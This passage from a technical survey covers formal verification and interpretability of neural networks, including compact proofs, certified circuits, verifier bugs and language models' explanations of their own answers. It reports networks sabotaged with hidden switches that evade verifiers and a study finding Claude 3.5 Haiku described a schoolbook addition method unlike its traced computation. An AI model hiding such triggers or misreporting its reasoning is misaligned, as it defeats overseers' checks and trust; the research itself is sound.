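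A circuit's components can be single neurons, convolutional filters (pattern detectors that slide across an image) or attention heads (the units that move information between words in a language model). To test whether a circuit is enough to produce an output, researchers run it without the rest of the network. Later steps still take inputs from the components outside the circuit, so researchers patch those components, replacing their activations with zeros, their averages over a dataset, or their values on another input. If the output stays the same, the circuit is sufficient for it.

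One candidate circuit for the loan network is h1 alone. With h2 patched to zero, the score is h1, and the circuit gets seven of the eight applicants right. It wrongly approves (0, 1, 1), an existing customer with a default and no steady income. Patching h2 with its average over the eight applicants, 0.25, gives a score of h1 − 0.5. The circuit again gets seven right, but now it correctly refuses (0, 1, 1) and wrongly refuses (0, 1, 0). Whether h1 "explains" a given decision therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of patch.

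Patching with values from other applicants is stricter. Across the eight applicants, h2 is either 0 or 1. For (1, 1, 0), the score becomes 3 or 1, and the circuit approves either way. For (1, 0, 0), patching in h2 = 1 from a defaulter without income lowers the score to 0, a refusal, even though income alone guarantees that applicant's approval. In this network, income both raises h1 and holds h2 at zero, and the patch undoes the second effect. So a proven set of sufficient features doesn't identify a sufficient circuit.

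### Turning an explanation into a bound

Patching on a handful of inputs is an experiment, not a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to derive a proof from a mechanistic explanation. They aim to prove that a model's average score over some distribution of inputs is at least b. In their experiments, the score is accuracy and all inputs are equally likely.

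Their proofs have two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, when run on any model with the given architecture, never returns a number above that model's true accuracy. The second is the record of running the program on one model's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They also measure tightness, which is the bound the program returns divided by the model's true accuracy.

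An empty proof guarantees only that a model's accuracy is at least 0%. A brute-force proof runs the model on every input and establishes its exact accuracy, but it is enormously long. A compact proof is shorter than brute force, and researchers hope that understanding the model's mechanism will keep the accuracy it guarantees well above 0%.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly requires the program to return a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation it receives as input is false. A skeptic can therefore accept the bound without first believing the explanation. A bad explanation can make the bound useless, but it can't push it above the true accuracy.

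### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and one attention head. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, so testing a model on all of them is still feasible. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head divides its attention among the four numbers. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 10 gets nearly 500 times the weight of a 5. The head then copies whatever it attends to. A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses the head but contributes very little.

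The "cubic" proof uses only part of this account. Because the head's output is a weighted average, the program doesn't need to check every sequence. Instead of 50, 10, 5, 20, it can check simpler sequences such as 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 5, 5, 20, which contain at most three different numbers. If the model gets all the relevant simpler sequences right, it must also get the original sequence right. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64), and the program saves further work by reusing intermediate results.

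The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid going through all triples by relying on more of the explanation, for example that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
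| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation that brute force does, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proof guarantees correct outputs on 70.2% of sequences and cannot rule out errors on the rest, though the models don't necessarily get those wrong.

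The mean+diff trick doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. When y = 0 the terms are 0 and 10, and when y = 1 they are 10 and 0. The sum is always 10, but a program that takes the worst case of each term separately gets a bound of 0, because it combines values of y that cannot occur together. The trick moves the average effect of y from one term into the other before looking for the worst case, which raises the bound to 10 in this example.

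The savings in computation are far larger for longer sequences. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

Whether a better explanation gives a better proof depends on which proofs are compared. Among proofs that simplify the attention step in the same way, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the simplification more closely. But across all 102 proof strategies, the ones that used more understanding had worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that people use understanding to compress the model, and compression loses information. A proof's bound is therefore a fair measure of an explanation only when compared with the bounds of proofs of similar length.

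### Why small errors add up

No explanation matches a trained network exactly, and a proof has to account for the difference. Gross and colleagues call this difference "structureless" when nobody can find a pattern in it. If 100 such errors each move a score up or down by 1 at random, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be around 10 in either direction. But a proof must allow for a total of 100 unless it can show that the errors cancel.

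The attention step in the four-number models depends on a product of several matrices, and that product is almost entirely one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. A program can compute the product and bound the rest. Simplifying each matrix first, and never multiplying them out in full, would take less computation. Each simplification introduces only a small error, but when Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the accuracy bound became trivial. Avoiding this requires the full multiplication, and so the computation that the shorter proof was meant to save.

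They speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors in a network don't compound. If so, better interpretability research would not solve the problem, because there would be no such reason to find. They suggest settling for heuristic estimates of the typical case, which would not provide a worst-case guarantee.

This also complicates using compact proofs to grade explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present them as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together. A tight, short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose proof is ambiguous because the explanation may be wrong or may be right about everything except some harmless noise.

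### Other tasks and architectures

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about which algorithm neural networks learn for combining the elements of a mathematical group. In their main example, the elements are the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, and the network must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing two given shuffles in a row. One earlier team had concluded that such networks use "group composition via representations", and another had argued for "coset concentration".

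The new explanation is that the network has learned sets of vectors that every shuffle merely rearranges. In the main example, one such set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. In an idealised version of the network, the score of a candidate answer z for inputs x and y therefore depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the shuffle that changes nothing exactly when z is correct. This means that the correct answer's lead in the idealised network is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program builds this idealised network, computes the lead, and bounds how far the real network's scores deviate from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the deviation is too small to overturn the lead.

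The proof based on the new explanation ran three times faster than brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and gave weaker guarantees for the rest. The team could not get a non-trivial bound from either earlier explanation, which favours the new one, although a cleverer method might turn the old ones into proofs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues mention related work from 2024 by Yip and others on addition with wrap-around, as on a clock. Yip's team found that the network's ReLUs approximate an integral, and used this to bound the model's error in linear time.

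In all these cases people had to work out a proof for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes a model's activations at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof bounds the distance between the model's activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction, layer by layer:

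ε_l ≤ K_l ε_(l−1) + e_l

Here ε_l is the error bound at layer l, K_l is the largest factor by which that layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and e_l is the error that layer adds. If every layer could at most double distances and added an error of 1, the bound after 12 layers would be 4,095, even if the real error were much smaller.

The bounds are vacuous for complete models but not for a single layer of ordinary neurons. Part of e_l comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the team trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlap. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In the middle layer, under a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance,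 compared with 10% without the penalty. This should make future proofs easier, but it isn't yet a proof about the whole model.

### Circuits with guarantees

Existing verifiers can prove a narrower claim. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits whose output provably stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output near particular inputs. They define two guarantees.

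A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the full network's for every input in a region, such as all images within a radius ε of a given one, while the activations outside the circuit are fixed, for example at zero. A circuit is patching-robust if, for a fixed input, its output stays within δ of the full network's when the activations outside the circuit take any values the network could produce on inputs in the region. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), patching h2 with values from any of the eight applicants can lower the score from 3 to 1, but no further. The circuit h1 is therefore patching-robust over those applicants at δ = 2 but not at δ = 1.

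Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one, which they call a siamese encoding. For input-robustness, the full network and a copy of the circuit receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the full network runs on an input that can vary within the region, and extra connections copy its activations into the places outside the circuit. The circuit runs on the original input, and the verifier compares its output with the full network's output on that same input.

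The search is the deletion algorithm again, with components of the network in place of input features and a verifier certifying each removal.

### Four grades of minimality

What counts as a smallest circuit is less obvious than it was for features. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six nodes and two yes-or-no inputs. Its output is the exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The nodes are

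v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0.

Equal values cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x2. Each circuit in the table also outputs x2 for every input.

| Circuit | Highest grade | What the grade requires | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six nodes | quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular node breaks it | v6 is unnecessary |
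| v1, v2, v3 | locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v2 and v3 can go together |
| v2, v4 | subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | v1 alone is smaller |
| v1 | cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer nodes | – |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v1 to v5, but that set is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five leaves something uncancelled. The full set of six is a better example of quasi-minimality.

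One pass of the deletion algorithm is enough for input features, because fixing an extra feature can never break a guarantee. Circuits lack this property, called monotonicity. In the XOR network, for example, v1 works alone but v1 and v2 together do not. A single pass of removals can therefore stop at a circuit that still contains an unnecessary pair of components. Repeated passes guarantee only local minimality and can take quadratically many checks in the number of components. A binary search needs logarithmically many checks but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

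Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity returns if a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any activations the network can produce separately must also be possible together. The loan network fails the second condition because it produces h1 = 3 only with steady income and h2 = 1 only without it, so the two can't occur together. Since two neurons are enough to violate this condition, it may well fail in realistic networks, and then a single pass of removals no longer guarantees subset-minimality.

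When monotonicity holds, the smallest circuits can be found using the same hitting-set idea that connects abductive and contrastive explanations. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks every circuit, and a smallest set that contains at least one component from every blocking set is a smallest possible circuit. For a digit classifier, listing the blocking sets of up to three neurons gave a lower bound on circuit size, and some circuits from the ordinary search matched that bound.

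### What the certified circuits cost

Hadad and colleagues tested their search on four small vision networks. For comparison, they ran the same search without a verifier, checking each removal only on the images themselves. They then used the verifier to find out how many of the resulting circuits were robust.

| Network | Components | Ordinary circuits that are input-robust | Seconds per certified circuit | Ordinary circuits that are patching-robust (zero / mean patching) | Seconds per certified circuit |
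|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 612 | 58.0% / 55.7% | 715 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 991 | 38.0% / 40.5% | 2,907 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 2,971 | 46.4% / 33.3% | 5,409 |
| TaxiNet aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 180 | 57.1% / 63.3% | 176 |

The ordinary searches took less than a third of a second on average. All the certified circuits are robust because the method never removes a component without a certificate. Certification added few components. On MNIST, for example, the input-robust circuits averaged 15.8 neurons and the ordinary ones 12.6.

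The ordinary search used no perturbed images, so it isn't surprising that its circuits often failed on them. A search that also sampled perturbed images would have been a stronger baseline. The failure rates also depend on the criterion. When the team required only that the winning class keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary MNIST circuits passed, up from 19.2%. Many of the original failures were probably shifts in the score that would not have changed the decision.

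The percentages also leave out cases where the verifier timed out. Timeouts made up at most 5% of cases for input-robustness but 31% for patching on CIFAR-10. If those cases were included, the share of zero-patched circuits on CIFAR-10 that are robust could be between about 32% and 63%.

A certified circuit can be almost as large as the full network. The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they did little to narrow down which parts of the network were responsible for the output. On MNIST, raising the input radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 out of 34 neurons. The certificates also apply only around the chosen images, and guaranteeing that a circuit still holds when the dataset changes requires a different method.

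### How far this reaches into large language models

None of these methods has produced a useful proof about how a complete large language model produces an output. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

However, researchers have proved properties of parts of language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the replacement networks that people often study instead of the model itself. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs a layer's activations from a short list of active features. Another, the transcoder, uses such a list to imitate the output of a layer's ordinary neurons. When someone reports that a language model used a certain feature, the feature usually belongs to a replacement network.

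Ladner and Althoff first reworded sentences and found that replacing a single word with a synonym was enough to change many of the 20 most active features. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, only about eight or nine of the 20 remained in the worst layer, though other replacements were more stable. In their example, an auditor reading the features would take "culture" to mean growing a pathogen before the change and workplace culture afterwards. Some of this instability may come from the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of these small rewordings.

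They then placed each replacement beside the layer it imitates, much as in the siamese encoding, and used a verifier to compute an upper bound on the largest difference between the two over a region of activations. An attack that searched for large differences gave a lower bound. In GPT-2 both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing mismatch is not only due to loose verification. Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 using the verifier's bounds cut the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording.

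These are exact guarantees about components of a real language model, and Ladner and Althoff also verified replacements for the larger Llama 3.2 1B. But each guarantee covers only one layer, over a region built from the activations that sampled rewordings produced at that layer. Connecting the layers into a proof about the whole model would require every possible output of one block to fall inside the region verified for the next. For GPT-2's layer 6, that region was about five times too small.

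## What a verified explanation leaves open

Understanding a neural network's decision takes more than a verifier's proof that certain features guarantee it. The proved claim has to be the one we wanted to know about, and the verifier has to be correct. The people who receive the claim also have to understand it, and they need some way to see the proof or confirm that it exists.

### Proving the wrong claim

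Robustness proofs for image classifiers usually cover only the images within a radius ε of one input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Shifting a handwritten 7 one pixel to the right changes pixel values by 1 wherever black and white pixels were side by side. A proof at radius ε = 0.1 covers only changes up to a tenth that size, so it doesn't cover the shifted 7, although it does cover a vast number of faint speckle patterns that no pen or scanner would produce.

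A larger radius can't fix this. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at ε = 0.5 the region around any image includes the uniformly grey one. A network that was robust at that radius around both a 7 and a 2 would have to classify the grey image as both. Verifying robustness to shifts requires a differently shaped region, such as all the images made by moving the digit up to two pixels in each direction. There are only 25 of them, so running the network on each one is enough to prove whether its classification stays the same.

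A proof can also miss the point because of how it describes the features. PyXAI is a public program that computes formal explanations for models built from decision trees, not for neural networks. In PyXAI's *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, its developers imagine a model that approves a medication for patients who are

(over 5 and not over 30) or (over 5 and unvaccinated).

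For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the standard definition gives one abductive explanation, "age = 25". It is true and provable, and no doctor would object to it. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions that the model tests, and one of them is "over 5 and not over 30". A doctor who knows that children must not take this medication would see at once that the model is wrong, because it would approve a six-year-old. The standard contrastive explanation, "age", is no more helpful than "age = 25", because it doesn't show which other ages would change the decision. Changing the age to 26, for example, would not.

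### When the checker is wrong

*Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, published by Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva in November 2025, reported that many of PyXAI's explanations were wrong, although its developers describe them as "correct". The developers conceded one bug. PyXAI mishandled ties in random forests, which decide by a vote among their trees. Suppose a forest of four trees refuses a loan when the vote is 2–2, but the explainer counts a tie as approval. It could then report that some features guarantee approval when they guarantee only a tie. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, version 1.1.1 fixed the bug.

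The developers blame most of the other discrepancies on a difference in definitions. Their critics looked for the smallest sets of features, whereas PyXAI looks for the smallest sets of conditions. The developers also say that some faulty contrastive explanations disappear once the program has a "domain theory", which records how the conditions are related (for example, that anyone over 30 is also over 5). They have an obvious interest in this account, but the medication example shows that the two definitions give different answers. The tie-breaking error is a bug under either definition. An ordinary user could not have detected any of this, since both sides call their results abductive explanations. Marques-Silva argues that formal guarantees matter only if people can check the explainers for bugs.

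Even a verifier without bugs can prove something that is false of the network in use. The proof is about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In double precision, a standard number format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. A computer therefore gets 0 for (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ but 1 for (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. The order in which a machine adds up a long sum depends on hardware, software and how many inputs it processes together, and can vary between runs.

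Szász and colleagues prove that the usual bounding methods can miss possible outputs when the order of addition is unknown. To test real verifiers, they gave the digit classifier hidden switches that respond to the computing environment, not the image. On one graphics processor, a sabotaged network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time. All ten verifier set-ups caught the easiest of four sabotaged networks, but none caught the one triggered by numerical precision or the hardest one triggered by the order of addition. However, no computing environment in the study set off the switch in that last network.

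Sabotaged networks are little evidence of how often this happens by accident. Rounding usually changes a score only slightly, so a proof that the winning class leads by a wide margin will probably hold in practice. Decisions near the boundary are less safe, and Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 that produced adversarial inputs just by reordering operations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding to find counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. Auditors who don't trust the developer have the most reason to worry about these errors.

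Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that avoids the problem. They expect such a verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which allows a bound on the rounding error.

### Certificates that a small program can check

One way to address worries about buggy verifiers is to use a proof-producing verifier, which outputs a certificate with its answer. A much smaller program, the checker, then confirms the certificate, so nobody has to trust the verifier.

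In the loan network, for example, the claim is that steady income guarantees approval, so a counterexample would need x1 = 1 and a score s below 1. The verifier splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the input to the second ReLU, x3 − x1, is negative. In the nonnegative case, the certificate is a list of multipliers.

| Known fact | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| h1 − 2x1 − x2 ≥ 0 (a ReLU's output is never below its input) | 1 |
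| x3 − x1 − h2 = 0 (this case) | 2 |
| x1 − 1 = 0 (steady income) | 4 |
| x2 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| 1 − x3 ≥ 0 | 2 |

The checker multiplies each line by its number and adds the results. All the x terms cancel, leaving h1 − 2h2 − 2 ≥ 0. Since s = h1 − 2h2, the score is at least 2, so this case contains no counterexample. A similar list rules out a counterexample in the other case. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic, which the checker can do in exact fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

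The checker must also confirm that the constraints describe the right network and that the cases cover every possibility. The certificate grows with the number of cases, which can be enormous. Certificates don't fix the rounding problem, because a proof in exact arithmetic describes the ideal network, while the deployed network rounds its results. A checker also can't determine whether the verified claim addresses the user's concern, such as shifted digits.

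### No explanation without semantics

A correct proof can still be about things that mean nothing to its reader. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that "there can be no explanation without semantics", where semantics is the relation between a sign and what it stands for. A neuron means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably correlates with what English speakers call whiskers.

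Their argument starts from counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. To find one, a program looks for an x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ f(x),

where d measures distance and y′ is the other decision. For a loan, the answer might be that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have led to approval. For a photograph, the same calculation typically returns an adversarial example that looks unchanged to a person. If the mathematics is the same, why does only the loan answer explain anything?

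Browne and Swift first consider two other ways to distinguish explanations from adversarial examples. One is the number of changes, since adversarial examples spread tiny changes over many pixels and good explanations change only a few things. But changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, and that explains nothing either. The other is whether the input could exist in the real world, but some adversarial images still fool networks after someone prints and photographs them. Browne and Swift settle on semantics because "income" means something to the applicant and the redness of one pixel doesn't. For image networks, they would look for meaning in the hidden layers. An explanation might then be that the network answered "building" because a neuron for hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and would have answered "car" at 0.87.

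*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues against equating the two. A classifier that never made a mistake would have no adversarial examples, because those have to be misclassified, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3. Freiesleben also points to image counterfactuals that seem meaningful without any concepts from hidden layers, including one in which changes to the lower-left stroke turn a 6 into a 5. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) takes a middle position and identifies conditions under which methods for producing the two are equivalent.

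Freiesleben is right that the two concepts differ, but this doesn't refute the thesis. The altered 6 is informative because a person can see a stroke and recognise a 5, so the meaning comes from the whole image and not from a hidden neuron. This weakens the proposed remedy more than the slogan, which seems roughly right for verified explanations. A proof that 137 pixels are enough for the answer "2" is about their brightness values, and the reader has to work out what they have in common. The tool in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* extracts its explanations from the logical proof and can display them visually, which helps a reader see a pattern but doesn't prove that the pattern is right.

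Walid Saba, writing in Communications of the ACM, accepts the slogan and concludes that nobody can ever explain a neural network. He argues that an activation of 0.87 could come from infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights, so the computation can't be run backwards to recover the combination that produced it. This argument is weak if you have the network. A score of 3 could also arise in many ways, but the loan trace records that h1 was 3 and h2 was 0, so there is nothing to recover. The trace lacks names for those numbers, which is the problem Browne and Swift started with.

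Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) also separates a formal account of a network from a semantic one but draws a more relaxed conclusion. People justify decisions to each other by citing beliefs and goals, not brain states. Zerilli argues that an explanation of roughly this form, even an incomplete or unrealistic one, is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. That may be enough for a judge reviewing a decision, but tracking behaviour is a demanding condition. The rival loan rule tracks every approval and refusal but is still wrong about defaults.

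### Translating certificates into prose

A program might be able to put a certificate into words for readers who can't follow it. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, did this at J.P. Morgan for certificates about financial compliance workflows, not neural networks. Such a certificate might list the steps by which a process can reach a particular state. The steps already have names, such as "SanctionsScreening", so the problem of what they mean is largely solved before the translation begins.

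One small network writes the explanation, copying the names of steps from the certificate. A second network receives only the text and tries to rebuild the certificate. An ordinary program compares the rebuilt certificate with the original, and the explanation passes if the rebuilt version contains no wrong facts.

The system produced an explanation that passed for 90.0% of 420 test certificates, but it could choose among up to 37 ways of generating each text. The best single way reached only 61.7%. The best pair of general-purpose language models reached 76.1%, without the same choice among attempts. The system's pass rate fell to 82.4% on sentence patterns that the networks had not seen in training.

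Of the 42 failures, 20 gave a step the wrong role in the proof, 14 left steps out, and 8 misdescribed the structure, for example by presenting a repeating cycle as a one-off opening sequence. Most contained just one wrong fact, but one can be enough to make a valid argument invalid.

The original certificate remains as strong as before, and anyone who keeps it can still check it, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the prose. A pass means only that a particular trained network recovered no false facts from the text. An explanation can omit part of the certificate and still pass, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that omissions from some kinds of certificate can undermine the proof. The check also wrongly rejects about 3.6% of the reference explanations.

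A pass also doesn't show that a person would understand the text in the same way, because two networks trained together might develop a private code. Rodriguez and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the words, which cut the pass rate from 61.7% to 6.2%, and concluded that the second network reads the text. But shuffling would also destroy a code based on the choice and order of words, so the test doesn't rule one out. The training on human-readable reference texts is better evidence against a code. People who run the workflows found the explanations comprehensible, but the team did not formally study human readers.

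People also make errors when they translate formal explanations into ordinary language. PyXAI's developers paraphrase one contrastive explanation for their 25-year-old patient as waiting five years and getting vaccinated. The formal condition requires an age over 30, but in five years the patient will be exactly 30.

### When the recipient cannot see the proof

The person affected by a decision often has no access to the model. In the Austrian credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, C-203/22), the customer was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. According to the judgment, the credit-scoring firm told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She could not have calculated her score from this statement or checked whether it was true.

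A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the firm owed her. The expert's list included:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answers. This comes close to a verifiable explanation, because she could recalculate her score with the formula and her own values.

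The Court of Justice put intelligibility first, so a formula alone is not enough, even if it is perfectly accurate. The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, a phrase that datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes from paragraph 66 of the ruling. But the customer cannot confirm a plain account of how different data would have changed the result.

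The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. Because the authority or court may see information that the customer can't, the customer has to trust its check of the explanation.

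Another way is to use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. ExpProof, published in 2025, applies this method to explanations. The firm first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. With each decision, the firm then proves that it knows weights that match the fingerprint and that, for this customer's data, these weights produce the decision and, by the published method, the explanation. The customer's software can check the proof without seeing the weights.

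The proof stops a firm from inventing an explanation or computing it from a more presentable model than the fingerprinted one, but it doesn't improve the explanation method. ExpProof works with LIME, whose scores have no agreed definition of correctness, so a customer could receive a valid proof that the firm had correctly computed a misleading score. LIME also samples inputs at random, and a firm that could choose the sample might try several and report the most flattering result, so the proof also has to verify the random sampling.

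In principle, the bank could use the same cryptography to prove a stronger claim. It could prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid certificate for "steady income guarantees approval", without revealing the weights or the certificate's multipliers, 1, 2, 4, 1 and 2. The applicant would then have a plain sentence with an exact meaning and a reason to believe it. For a large network, the bank would first have to find such a certificate.

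## The reasons a language model gives for its own answers

Most people who want a reason for a decision expect a sentence rather than a formal proof. A language model can write such a sentence for any answer it gives, worded to suit the reader. This kind of explanation is easier to use than a proven set of features, but much harder to trust.

### What a short answer does well

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things to each other. He concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative, which Miller calls the foil. They expect one or two causes, picked to fit what they already know.

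Suppose the loan network refuses an existing customer who has a recent default and no steady income. The only abductive explanation is the pair "no steady income and a recent default". If she asks why she was refused when her brother, who also has an account and no steady income, got a loan, "your default" is a complete answer. If she asks the same about a colleague who has an account and got a loan despite a default, the complete answer is "your income". Each answer is shorter than the abductive explanation and more relevant to her question. A contrastive question is also easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that such a question can have a complete answer even if nobody knows all the causes, because only the difference between the two cases matters.

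Miller gives the example of an imaginary program that classifies arthropods. Its spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, and its beetles have six legs, two eyes and two wings. When a user asks why a picture was labeled "spider" instead of "beetle", the program cites only the legs. The user objects that an octopus can also have eight legs, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. The user had misunderstood what the program is for, and no set of input features could have cleared that up.

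Extra detail can make an explanation misleading. Miller describes an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, who told participants that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both groups. The effect disappeared when researchers told participants in a later experiment that the facts were a random selection, presumably because participants stopped assuming that each fact was there for a reason. A formal explanation that includes extra pixels because the verifier couldn't rule them out probably misleads readers in the same way.

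In another experiment, people explained why a young man called George had assaulted someone after a school fight. They changed their explanation depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the fight. Miller connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, such as being relevant and saying no more than necessary. Another of Grice's rules is not to say things without sufficient evidence, and listeners normally assume that speakers follow it. That assumption is reasonable for a loan officer who has read the file, but much riskier for a language model.

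### Where a language model's reasons come from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far. If a user asks it to explain an answer it has given, it writes the explanation the same way, from text that now includes the answer. The activations that produced the answer can still influence the explanation, so the model could in principle use them to report how it reached the answer.

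Ordinary training doesn't check whether the reasons a language model gives for an answer match the computation that produced it. Training on human writing rewards the reasons a person would have written, and further training on people's ratings rewards the reasons that raters like. The raters can't see the computation, so they judge how plausible the reasons sound.

Older systems were explicitly trained to imitate human explanations. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, collected about 570,000 human-written explanations of how pairs of sentences are related, and trained networks to write similar ones. One explanation was that if a woman is walking her dog in the park, then a person is in the park, because a woman is a person. But the trained networks could generate contradictory explanations, one stating that an image contained a dog and another that the same image didn't.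 Camburu notes that such a contradiction means either that the explanations misdescribe how the network decides or that the network decides badly. You can't tell which from the text alone. Even consistent explanations may not describe how a network decides, since it could give the same false reason every time.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's stated reason for an answer with the computation behind it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

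The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced for 36 + 59 worked differently from the method the model described. One path used features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. A parallel path worked out the last digit from a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. They found the same features active when the conversation included the request for an explanation.

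They also tested the last-digit feature by having the model complete the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for "6 plus 9" was active. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the model's prediction to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

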